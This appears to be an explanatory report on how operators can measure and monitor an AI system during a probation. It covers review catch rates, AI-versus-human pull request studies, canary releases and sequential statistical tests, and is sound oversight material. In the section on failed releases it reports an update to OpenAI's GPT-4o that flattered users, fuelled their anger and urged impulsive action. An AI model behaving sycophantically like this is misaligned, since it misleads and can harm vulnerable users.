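The three numbers also help the insurer find the cause when results get worse. If the final error rate doubles to 2 per cent, the AI may be making twice as many errors, or the adjuster may be catching only 60 per cent of them instead of 80. The insurer would fix the AI in the first case and reduce the adjuster's workload in the second.

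The catch rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on errors that the reviewer missed. If the insurer counted only the adjuster's 40 corrections, it would put the draft error rate at 4 per cent and assume that she caught every error. Utah's figures on Doctronic have the same gap, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved.

Somebody else therefore has to recheck a random sample of the drafts the adjuster passed. Ten of those 960 drafts are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about two errors, and the insurer would need to combine several months of samples to get a reliable estimate. It could also slip drafts it knows to be wrong into her queue and count how many she catches, provided it stops the rest before they reach a customer. This is faster, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

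The insurer should also check some of the drafts she changed. If she wrongly altered five of the 950 correct drafts, 15 bad decisions would go out instead of ten, and the true final error rate would be 1.5 per cent.

### AI and human code compared

Software projects are a good place to compare AI with people, because many publish every change. A contributor proposes changes in a pull request, which the project's maintainers either merge (accept) or close. Researchers have compared AI and human pull requests on acceptance, defects and how long the code lasts.

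Maintainers seem to accept AI work slightly less often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent of human-written ones.

A much larger study shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests for files that set up servers and networks. They separated AI agents openly identified as the author from "silent" agents, which left traces in the history but whose work developers usually submitted under their own names. Maintainers merged 87.4 per cent of the silent agents' requests and 78.9 per cent of the human ones. But developers tended to use silent agents in projects that accept most requests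 from anyone. Within the same project, maintainers merged the silent agents' requests 4 percentage points less often than human ones, and the openly identified agents' requests 10.4 points less often.

Acceptance is a poor measure of quality in any case. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 AI pull requests that researchers inspected by hand, concludes that outcomes alone cannot measure an agent's performance. A maintainer may close a good request because someone else has already fixed the problem, or accept a poor one after repairing it. According to a summary in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), only 35.7 per cent of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

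The evidence on defects is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and her co-authors found that 3.68 per cent of 2,012 merged AI requests needed a later change to repair a fault within 30 days, compared with 2.34 per cent of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for AI, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. People checked samples of the repairs, and an AI model judged the rest.

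*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found a different result using overlapping data. It compared 2,275 merged AI requests with 2,275 human ones in Python projects, and the AI requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The two studies counted different things. The same agent made about 70 per cent of the repairs to AI code that Takerngsaksiri's team found, and a developer with an agent may fix small faults that others would leave. How people use agents could therefore explain part of the higher repair rate. Barrak's team also found no difference in a narrower test. In 2,645 matched pairs from the same projects, 10.4 per cent of AI requests and 10.3 per cent of human ones introduced at least one of six design flaws that can waste computing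 resources.

These studies mostly measure code after a developer or maintainer has had a chance to correct it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code generated by three AI models and found more high-risk security flaws in the AI code. AI drafts could be worse than human code, and merged AI code about as good, if review removes the difference. To find out, researchers would need the drafts, the corrections and the final code from the same projects.

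*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) has the longest follow-up, tracking 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, people or agents had changed 28.0 per cent of the AI lines and 34.5 per cent of the human lines, which is evidence against the fear that AI code is disposable and has to be rewritten almost at once. The difference did not appear in the first two weeks, so a short trial would have missed it.

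The result depends on how the researchers counted. They gave every request equal weight so that a few enormous ones would not dominate. When they gave every line equal weight instead, the difference could have been due to chance. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. In its data on 120 projects, half of all lines lasted at least 3.0 years, or at least 1.3 years if every moved or edited line counted as dead. About a quarter of lines disappeared along with their file or in a large deletion, which often reflects a decision about a whole feature and reveals little about any one line.

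Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. A line of code may last because it works, because nobody has found its fault, or because nobody uses that part of the program. Rahman's team therefore looked at why people changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6 per cent of the changes to AI code and 32.5 per cent of the changes to human code, too small a gap to suggest many hidden defects.

Most of the AI code in these studies was written in 2025, by models that the laboratories have since replaced several times. The results also differ between products. Lines from GitHub Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human lines, while lines from Devin, a more independent agent, lasted about as long as human ones. A project deciding how far to trust an AI today should use these studies mainly as examples of how to measure an AI's work, and should record its own results separately for each model and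 version.

### Mixed authorship

One objection to separate records is that much work has no single author. A programmer may plan a change, have an AI write it and then rewrite half of it. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged requests that a widely used dataset attributed to AI. An agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67 per cent of them, an agent and a person together in 22 per cent, and a person alone in 6 per cent. The rest were unclear.

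When the researchers removed the requests that turned out to be human work, the result of their comparison barely changed. An imperfect label can still be useful if somebody checks a sample to estimate how often it is wrong.

More detailed labels also help. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes picoclaw, a project whose contributors must choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, showed that an agent could easily add notes on whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests. During a probation, saving every draft and edit is even better, because nobody then has to choose a category from memory.

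Reviews can also come from people, AI agents or both. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 AI pull requests in popular projects and found a recorded review for fewer than four in ten. Of those with a review, 59 per cent had been reviewed only by other AI agents. If a record only marks work as "reviewed", readers can't tell whether it was checked by an experienced programmer or by another copy of the same model, which may share the same blind spots.

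### Hidden use

People have good reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it counts against them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed pull requests simply because the requests looked AI-generated, or because they refused on principle to review such code. The kernel's guidance allowed maintainers to give AI-assisted work lower priority or reject it without a detailed review, so contributors who disclosed their use of AI took a risk they could have avoided by hiding it.

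In the data that Barrak and his co-authors collected, requests from silent agents outnumbered those from openly identified agents by 2.6 to 1. A researcher who relied on open labels would have missed nearly three-quarters of the AI requests the study identified. The study counted AI work as human if it left no trace.

The insurer could have the same problem in its comparison group. Suppose its clerks secretly use a chatbot for a quarter of their claims, and the chatbot gets 9 per cent of those wrong. The clerks' apparent error rate would rise from 3 to 4.5 per cent, and the official AI, which also has a 9 per cent error rate, would look less bad by comparison.

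An employer can deal with undisclosed AI use more easily than an open-source project can. It can have its software log the AI's work automatically and promise not to punish clerks who report using other tools. Some open-source projects try to reward disclosure instead. The project behind Terraform, a tool for managing servers, asks AI agents to identify themselves in the title of a request so that it gets "expedited processing".

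### How a label affects the judge

A label can also change how people judge the work. In Barrak's data, maintainers merged 86.6 per cent of pull requests containing GitHub Copilot's work when a developer submitted them and 70.3 per cent when Copilot did. This may be prejudice, but the developers may also have chosen the better work or improved it first. Maintainers merged Claude's work at about the same rate either way. The researchers read 60 refused AI requests and found only four that were closed for reasons explicitly concerning AI-generated work, although many others had no stated reason.

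The insurer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the label in the record but hiding it from the people who measure the results. Its senior adjusters already re-examine claims without knowing who decided them. The insurer should also put every decision into the same standard format, since writing style can reveal which decisions were the AI's. X labels AI notes for its users. If the people who rate the notes also see the label, their ratings may partly reflect what they think of AI.

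Hiding the label makes it harder for a reviewer to look for the mistakes that AI tends to make. The insurer can get the benefits of both showing and hiding the label by showing it to the adjuster who reviews a draft and hiding it from the one who later checks a sample.

### One standard for everyone

Some people think it is a mistake to separate AI work from human work, and that reviewers should judge both by the same standard. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes bans on AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The current Linux kernel documentation holds the human who submits a change fully responsible for it. The Debian project, which produces a widely used version of Linux, voted in August to require quality but leave disclosure of AI use optional.

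This view has a lot in its favour. A bug does the same damage whoever wrote it, and a stricter standard for AI encourages people to lie about using it. A single standard also protects users from bad human work, which a special rule for AI would not cover.

But an organisation can hold all work to one standard and still keep separate figures for people and AI. X uses the same algorithm to judge notes by both, and marks which notes are by AI. Separate figures matter because review is imperfect. In the insurer's case, the same adjuster applies the same standard to every decision, yet 1 per cent of decisions that began as AI drafts are still wrong, compared with 0.6 per cent of those that began with a clerk. She cannot see that difference in any single file, and the insurer needs to know about it before it gives the AI more claims.

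## Comparing the new system with a control: software canarying

The 1 per cent error rate on reviewed AI drafts was useful only because the insurer could compare it with the 0.6 per cent rate for clerks' drafts. A separate record of the AI's results doesn't show how the same cases would have turned out without the AI, so the insurer needs a control to estimate that. Software engineers have long used controls, because large online services change constantly and any change may break them.

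### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

The easiest comparison is with the previous month, but it can mislead because the mix of claims changes. Suppose the insurer's clerks wrongly refuse 3 per cent of small claims in November. The AI takes over all small claims in December and wrongly refuses 4 per cent, so it looks worse than the clerks. But storms in December bring in many claims with missing paperwork, and the clerks would have wrongly refused 5 per cent that month, more than the AI did. In a quiet month, the same comparison could make the AI look better than the clerks when it is worse.

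Google warns that time is one of the biggest sources of change in the figures engineers watch. A team that releases a change on a Monday and compares the results with Sunday's may mostly be measuring the difference between a working day and a weekend. A before-and-after comparison also means releasing the new version to every user at once. A serious fault may show up sooner, but it affects every user until engineers restore the old version.

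### How Google runs a canary

With a canary, the old and new versions run at the same time. Engineers first decide how much traffic the new version will receive. Google starts from the error budget, the amount of failure a service can afford. Suppose a service aims to answer 99.9 per cent of requests successfully and normally manages 99.95 per cent, which leaves 0.05 per cent to spare. In the worst case, the new version fails every request. A canary with 0.05 per cent of the traffic could then run all the time without making the service miss its target. If it runs for only half an hour a day, or one forty-eighth of the time, its share can be 48 times as large, or 2.4 per cent:

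largest share = spare failure rate ÷ fraction of the time the canary runs

This simple model assumes steady traffic and treats all failures as equally bad. Google notes that the model leaves out incidents such as data leaks. The insurer would have the same problem if its budget counted a late reply and a wrongly refused claim for a burnt-down house as one failure each.

The share also has to be large enough to include a representative sample of requests. A few are enough if the service's requests are nearly identical, but the number needed grows as they become more varied.

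How long a canary lasts depends partly on how often the team releases changes. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. A team that releases daily therefore cannot run each canary for a week. The canary also has to last at least as long as one piece of work, which matters for long jobs such as encoding a video.

The period over which monitoring software adds up errors can also make a canary's results misleading. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and engineers judge it by the errors from the past hour, an unrelated fault from before the canary began may count against the new version.

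Google recommends using perhaps a dozen measures at most, and choosing those that best reflect problems users notice. For a simple web service, the best are probably failed requests and slow replies. Processor use is a worse choice because it can rise without affecting anyone, or when another program on the same machine is busy. Any change in a measure should also be likely to come from the new version. A count of "page not found" errors is less suitable for this reason, since it may jump when somebody shares a mistyped address on a popular forum.

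Using every available measure produces false alarms. If 20 independent checks each have a 2 per cent chance of failing a good version, about a third of good versions will fail at least one. Google suggests starting with a very small canary and looking only for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes. If the new version passes, engineers can give it more traffic and use subtler measures that need more data.

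*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes CAS, a tool that automatically evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes at Google every day. The release software specifies which machines have the new version, which ones form the control and what period to examine. CAS needs at least five minutes of data. It checks each measure, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and returns a pass or a fail. One failed check normally fails the whole change. The release software can then continue the release, restore the old version or alert a person.

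The designers left out a confidence score for the verdict because each team would then have needed its own rule for acting on the score. The insurer could likewise have its adjusters' report end in a plain "pass" or "fail".

CAS checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. If both get worse together, the canary can pass, so Google advises engineers to check fixed targets as well.

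A second weakness comes from CAS learning to ignore failures that are typical of a program. This keeps one erratic measure from blocking every release, but if engineers keep retrying a dangerous change, CAS eventually treats the danger as normal and stops flagging it. Engineers have also released broken versions despite its warnings, often because they did not trust such a complex tool.

Canaries seem to work, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that use them. Davidovič and Beyer report that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google without it have noticeably more of them, though those groups may also be less careful in other ways. The CAS team considered ignoring some failed checks to measure the damage, but decided that outages vary too much for a clear result. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, which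 makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services.

### Kayenta's control group and rank test

Kayenta, a free tool that Google and Netflix developed together, compares the new version of a program with a freshly started copy of the old one. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that engineers start two small groups of servers at the same time, typically with three servers in each. One group runs the new version and the other, called the baseline, runs the old one. The two groups receive a small share of the traffic, such as 1 per cent, and the existing servers carry on as before. The existing servers would make a worse control because they have been running for some time and have stored data they often need, so they may answer faster than any server that has just started.

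The insurer follows the same principle when its senior adjusters re-examine equal numbers of the AI's and the clerks' claims from the same months.

Davidovich and Chamley suggest testing the comparison itself by giving both groups the same version. The tool should then find no difference. The insurer could try this with two random groups of 400 claims that clerks decided. Even if the true error rate were 3 per cent in both groups, the measured rates would differ by a percentage point or more nearly half the time, so the insurer would learn not to read much into a single month's results.

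They also recommend testing the canary tool on a version that engineers know is faulty, to make sure the tool fails it. The tool should itself start on a kind of probation, with a person confirming each verdict, or in shadow mode, where its verdicts don't affect releases.

Kayenta compares the two groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which relies on ranks instead of averages. If it has 50 measurements of response time from each group, the minimum that Davidovich and Chamley recommend, the test ranks all 100 together from fastest to slowest. If the new version makes no difference, measurements from the two groups will be scattered evenly through the ranking. If it is slower, the canary's measurements will gather at the slow end.

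The test compares every canary measurement with every control measurement, and U is the number of pairs in which the canary was slower. With 50 measurements in each group, there are 2,500 pairs, so U should be near 1,250 if the versions are equally fast. A single ten-minute delay could badly distort an average, but it hardly affects U because it counts only as the slowest of the 100 measurements.

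According to *How canary judgment works*, in the documentation for the release software Spinnaker, the included Kayenta tool flags a measure only if it meets two conditions. Kayenta estimates the difference between the groups and calculates a 98 per cent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. The whole interval must lie beyond a quarter of the estimated difference, and the change must be larger than the team allows.

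Suppose the team allows a slowdown of 20 per cent. The old version takes 200 milliseconds and the new one takes 246, which is 46 milliseconds, or 23 per cent, longer. If the range for that difference runs from 30 to 62 milliseconds, the tool flags the slowdown, because the lower end, 30, is more than a quarter of 46. If the measurements are noisier and the range runs from 5 to 90, the new version passes, because 5 is below that threshold.

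A pass therefore means only that the tool found no clear evidence of harm. That standard is reasonable for routine software changes, most of which are harmless and easy to reverse, but it is too lenient for an AI that is new to a job. When the results are too noisy to judge, the insurer should extend the trial. But checking every day and stopping at the first good result would make the AI more likely to pass by chance.

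Missing data can also make a canary look better than it is. Kayenta groups the measures and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The score counts as a success, a failure or a marginal result, and a person can decide the marginal ones. A group with no data does not lower the score, although the canary fails automatically when at least half of all its measures lack data. The insurer's record will have many empty entries for later outcomes, and the insurer should not count a claim as correct just because no ombudsman has ruled on it yet.

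### Four releases that went wrong

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a file of instructions for spotting new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike sent such files out quickly and without stages.

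CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's 21 fields and the 20 values the software supplied. In earlier tests and updates, the 21st field had contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to look for the missing value. The July update required a specific match in that field, so the software tried to read a value past the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

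A canary on a few thousand computers would very probably have caught this, because a crash is immediate and hard to miss. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier ones had worked, but none of those had used the part that failed. It has since started releasing these files in stages too. An AI operator could make the same mistake by running trials of new models but not of changes to their instructions.

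Google Cloud released faulty code in stages in 2025, and the staged release did not reveal the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full report. On 29 May engineers added new code to the system that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits, and released it region by region. The code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. Someone made such a change on 12 June, and the new policy contained blank fields that the code could not handle. Google copied the policy to every region within seconds, and the system crashed in all of them.

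Google had built a switch for turning off the new code. Its engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched the code off everywhere within 40. Some larger regions took longer to recover, one of them about 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Google could not post a public notice for about an hour because the outage had also taken down its status page. An operator that plans to reset a system should make sure that the off switch and the monitoring still work when the system fails.

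The new code never ran during the two weeks without trouble, so those weeks did not test it. For the same reason, if the insurer gives its AI a new rule on flood damage during a dry summer, it should count how often the AI has used the rule.

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o was what the company measured. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April.

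OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version. The model's behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

People often like to hear that they are right, so a sycophantic model can do well in a popularity test. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training for this update, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. OpenAI needed a separate check for flattery and did not have one. The insurer would have a similar problem if it judged its AI by customer satisfaction, because an AI that paid every claim would score very well. OpenAI said it would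 add tests for sycophancy and would let testers' concerns block a release even when the figures looked good.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs affecting the systems that run the models at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

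InfoQ (2025) reports that the bugs at first looked like normal variation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. A second bug overlapped with it, affecting some requests to the same model from 26 August.

An overall average can hide faults that affect so few requests. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and an operator that does this should keep separate figures for each. A comparison between two models may also miss a fault if both run on the same faulty servers, which is another reason to check results against fixed targets.

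### What is harder with AI

A web server reports an error code when it fails to answer a request, but an AI that gives a confident wrong answer appears to have succeeded. People or another AI therefore have to judge a sample of the answers, which is slow and introduces disagreements like those among Utah's physicians. Noisy judgments make a real difference between the two systems harder to detect, so under a rule like Kayenta's, a worse system is more likely to pass.

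Harm, such as that from a wrongly refused claim, may appear long after the comparison ends. A chatbot's flattery may do most of its damage over weeks of conversation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Early results can also be misleadingly good. Three of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed said the gains from new ideas typically shrink at later stages of release. This is probably partly because teams, like drug companies, take forward whatever did best at the start, and some of those early results were lucky. Another possible reason is that early users differ from later ones.

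Staff and early adopters tried CrowdStrike's software first, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" stage for people who wanted to give feedback. Volunteers are good at finding faults because they are willing to report them, but their results are a poor guide to how often a fault will affect other users. An optional trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o might have attracted confident people who enjoyed looking for flaws, but few of the lonely or distressed people for whom flattery was most dangerous.

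A control group of volunteers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's customers volunteer to have the AI decide their claims, and they fill in their forms unusually well. Both the AI and the clerks wrongly refuse 2 per cent of these customers' claims, so the AI looks as good as the clerks. But the AI makes more mistakes on incomplete forms and would wrongly refuse 6 per cent of everyone else's claims. If it decided all the claims, it would wrongly refuse 5.6 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for the clerks.

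The insurer avoids this by choosing claims at random. An operator that has to start with volunteers can use them to find obvious faults and then test the system on a random sample of all users before a general release.

Shadow mode doesn't need volunteers, but nobody reacts to the AI's output. Google describes a form of it called teeing, in which engineers copy live requests to the new version and discard its replies. Copying requests can distort the results. For example, if both versions share a store of recent data, the new one may look faster than it is because the old one has already fetched the data.

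Conversations are especially hard to test in shadow mode. A user's second message responds to the old system's reply, so the test can't show how the new system's first reply would have affected the rest of the conversation. If OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update this way, no user would have seen the flattery, and OpenAI's staff could have found it only by looking for it in the answers.

### When the control changes

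Even a well-chosen control can mislead if the people in it start to work differently. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

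| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Examinations with the AI did 2.9 percentage points better than unaided examinations in the same period, but 3.1 points worse than the doctors' earlier unaided examinations. Either gap could be due to chance. The six-point fall in the doctors' unaided results is less likely to be, and the researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive without it. If so, some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already made worse.

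But the fall is itself a before-and-after result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but other conditions changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers did not record. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

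A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but afterwards they were not clearly better or worse than before.

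The Norwegian results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for those experienced doctors, but don't rule out a smaller one. The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without the AI, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it completely before the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a possibility that operators should test for, but not yet an established effect.

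The insurer's control could change for simpler reasons. Clerks who know that the insurer is comparing them with an AI may work more carefully than usual. The AI may also pass its hardest claims to the clerks, which would raise their error rate even if they worked as well as before. To keep these transfers from making the AI look better than it is, the insurer should count each claim in the group to which it was first assigned, whoever decides it.

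The insurer can check whether working alongside the AI changes the clerks' error rate by recording that rate for several months before the trial and keeping the AI out of one office during it. Suppose the rate then rises from 3 to 5 per cent in the offices that use the AI, and from 3 to 4 per cent in the office that doesn't. Something that affected every office, such as bad weather, probably explains one point of the increase, and the other point may come from working alongside the AI. This calculation assumes that, without the AI, the clerks' error rate would have changed equally in every office, so the insurer should choose a comparison office with similar claims and a similar record before the trial.

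## How much evidence is enough

A fair control shows whether the insurer's AI did better or worse than the clerks on the claims they handled. The insurer still has to decide how many claims it needs before it can trust the result. That number depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

### When nothing has gone wrong

The simplest record is one with no failures. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the length of the run limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would make the run only 5 per cent likely:

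(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to complications surgeons have not yet seen, and advised using it only for more than 30 patients.

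The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 per cent after 250 clean cases, the size of Doctronic's first phase in Utah, and 0.24 per cent after 1,250, the size of the first two phases together. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 250 clean cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 100.

The same reasoning gives the chance of discovering a particular fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance that it appears at least once in 250 cases is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or 22 per cent. In 1,250 cases the chance is 71 per cent, so even the longer trial would miss the fault more than a quarter of the time.

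These figures assume that somebody checks every case. If reviewers check a random 10 per cent, the system will handle 10,000 cases on average before they first see the fault, and by then it will have made the mistake about ten times.

A record with failures is still useful, but each failure raises the upper bound. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. To support the same claim, an operator therefore needs about 58 per cent more cases with one failure than with none, and about twice as many with two.

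The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging drug safety, points out. This is often where a record turns out to be thin. If the insurer's 1,200 claims include a dozen for houses that burnt down, and the AI decided all 12 correctly, its error rate on such claims could still be as high as 22 per cent. (With so few cases, the insurer has to solve the original equation, because the shortcut gives 25.)

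The rule of three is less useful when some bad outcomes would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none of them developed liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases among such patients even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size. For the same reason, the insurer needs its clerks' results as a comparison.

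### Looking at the results more than once

The insurer will probably check the figures every month, and it may be tempted to promote the AI the first time they look good. When there is no real difference, a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level still has a one in 20 chance of finding one. Each extra check raises the chance of at least one such false alarm, to about 14 per cent after five checks of a growing set of data. That is lower than the 23 per cent for five tests on entirely separate data, because each check includes the earlier results.

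Companies that test changes to their websites use the term "peeking" for checking the results before a test ends. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false alarm rate rose above 8 per cent with two looks at the results and above 11 per cent with four.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two treatments that each worked for 30 per cent of patients. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment had worked for 45 patients and the other for 29. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good treatments, was 0.042, low enough to pass the usual test. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have announced a benefit that did not exist. At the trial's full size, the same gap of 16 patients would have had a p-value of 0.212,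 too high to pass.

Clinical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, in what are called group-sequential designs. Ciolino and her co-authors compare three sets of thresholds for a trial with five looks:

| Method | First four looks | Final look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | p below about 0.016 | p below about 0.016 |
| Peto | p below 0.001 | p below 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Very strict at first, then gradually easier | p below about 0.04 |

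The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds probably suit a probation best, since they make it hardest to succeed when there is least data. They also require little extra data. The plan for a trial in intensive care, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, used thresholds of 0.15, 1.81 and 4.37 per cent at its three looks. This kept the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent and raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

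A strong result can still end a trial early. Researchers in Brazil tested a procedure that removes blood clots from the brains of stroke patients, and planned to stop the trial at their first look at the results if the p-value was below 0.0125. When 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, and the researchers stopped recruiting.

The insurer can check for bad results as often as it likes without making a bad AI more likely to pass. Similarly, Ciolino and her co-authors note that stopping a drug trial because the treatment looks hopeless does not increase the risk of approving a useless drug. The insurer could therefore check every week whether to withdraw the AI, but consider promoting it only on a few dates fixed in advance. With frequent checks, however, it may withdraw a good AI after an unlucky month.

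*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline that many medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, recommends that researchers explain any interim analyses and stopping rules. An AI operator should do the same, because readers cannot interpret a good result without knowing how many times the operator checked for one.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed a test that people can apply after every case. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, he described the method in 1945, and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War.

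Suppose the insurer would approve an AI that gets 1 per cent of claims wrong and reject one that gets 3 per cent wrong. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing the good AI and the same risk of passing the bad one. After each verdict from the senior adjusters, it calculates how much better the results fit a 3 per cent error rate than a 1 per cent one.

The bad AI is three times as likely to make a wrong decision, so each wrong decision multiplies the evidence against the AI on trial by 3. The bad AI is slightly less likely to make a correct decision, at 97 per cent compared with 99, so each correct decision multiplies the evidence by 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. The trial continues until the running product reaches 19, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, and the AI fails, or falls to 1/19 and the AI passes.

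An AI that makes no mistakes passes after 145 correct decisions, because 0.9798 to the power of 145 is about 1/19. Each mistake adds about 54 to the number of correct decisions it needs.

| Mistakes so far | Correct decisions needed to pass | The AI fails if the mistakes all occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 199 | – |
| 2 | 252 | – |
| 3 | 306 | The first 20 decisions |
| 4 | 360 | The first 75 decisions |

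Wald's test usually needs fewer cases than a test with a fixed number of cases. If the AI's true error rate is 1 per cent, Wald's test would need about 300 decisions on average, while a fixed test with the same risks would need about 500. Wald's test also stops a very bad AI quickly, since three mistakes in the first 20 decisions are enough to stop it.

The test can take a long time when the AI's true error rate lies between the two rates the insurer chose. It will almost certainly end at some point, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that it may go on for ever and suggests this as a reason why clinical trials rarely use it. At an error rate of about 1.8 per cent, the insurer would need nearly 400 decisions on average, but some trials would run much longer, and the AI would be about as likely to pass as to fail. The insurer should set a maximum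 length and decide in advance what happens if the AI reaches it without a verdict.

Stopping early also saves little if the AI keeps deciding claims while the adjusters are months behind.

### Disasters too rare to test for

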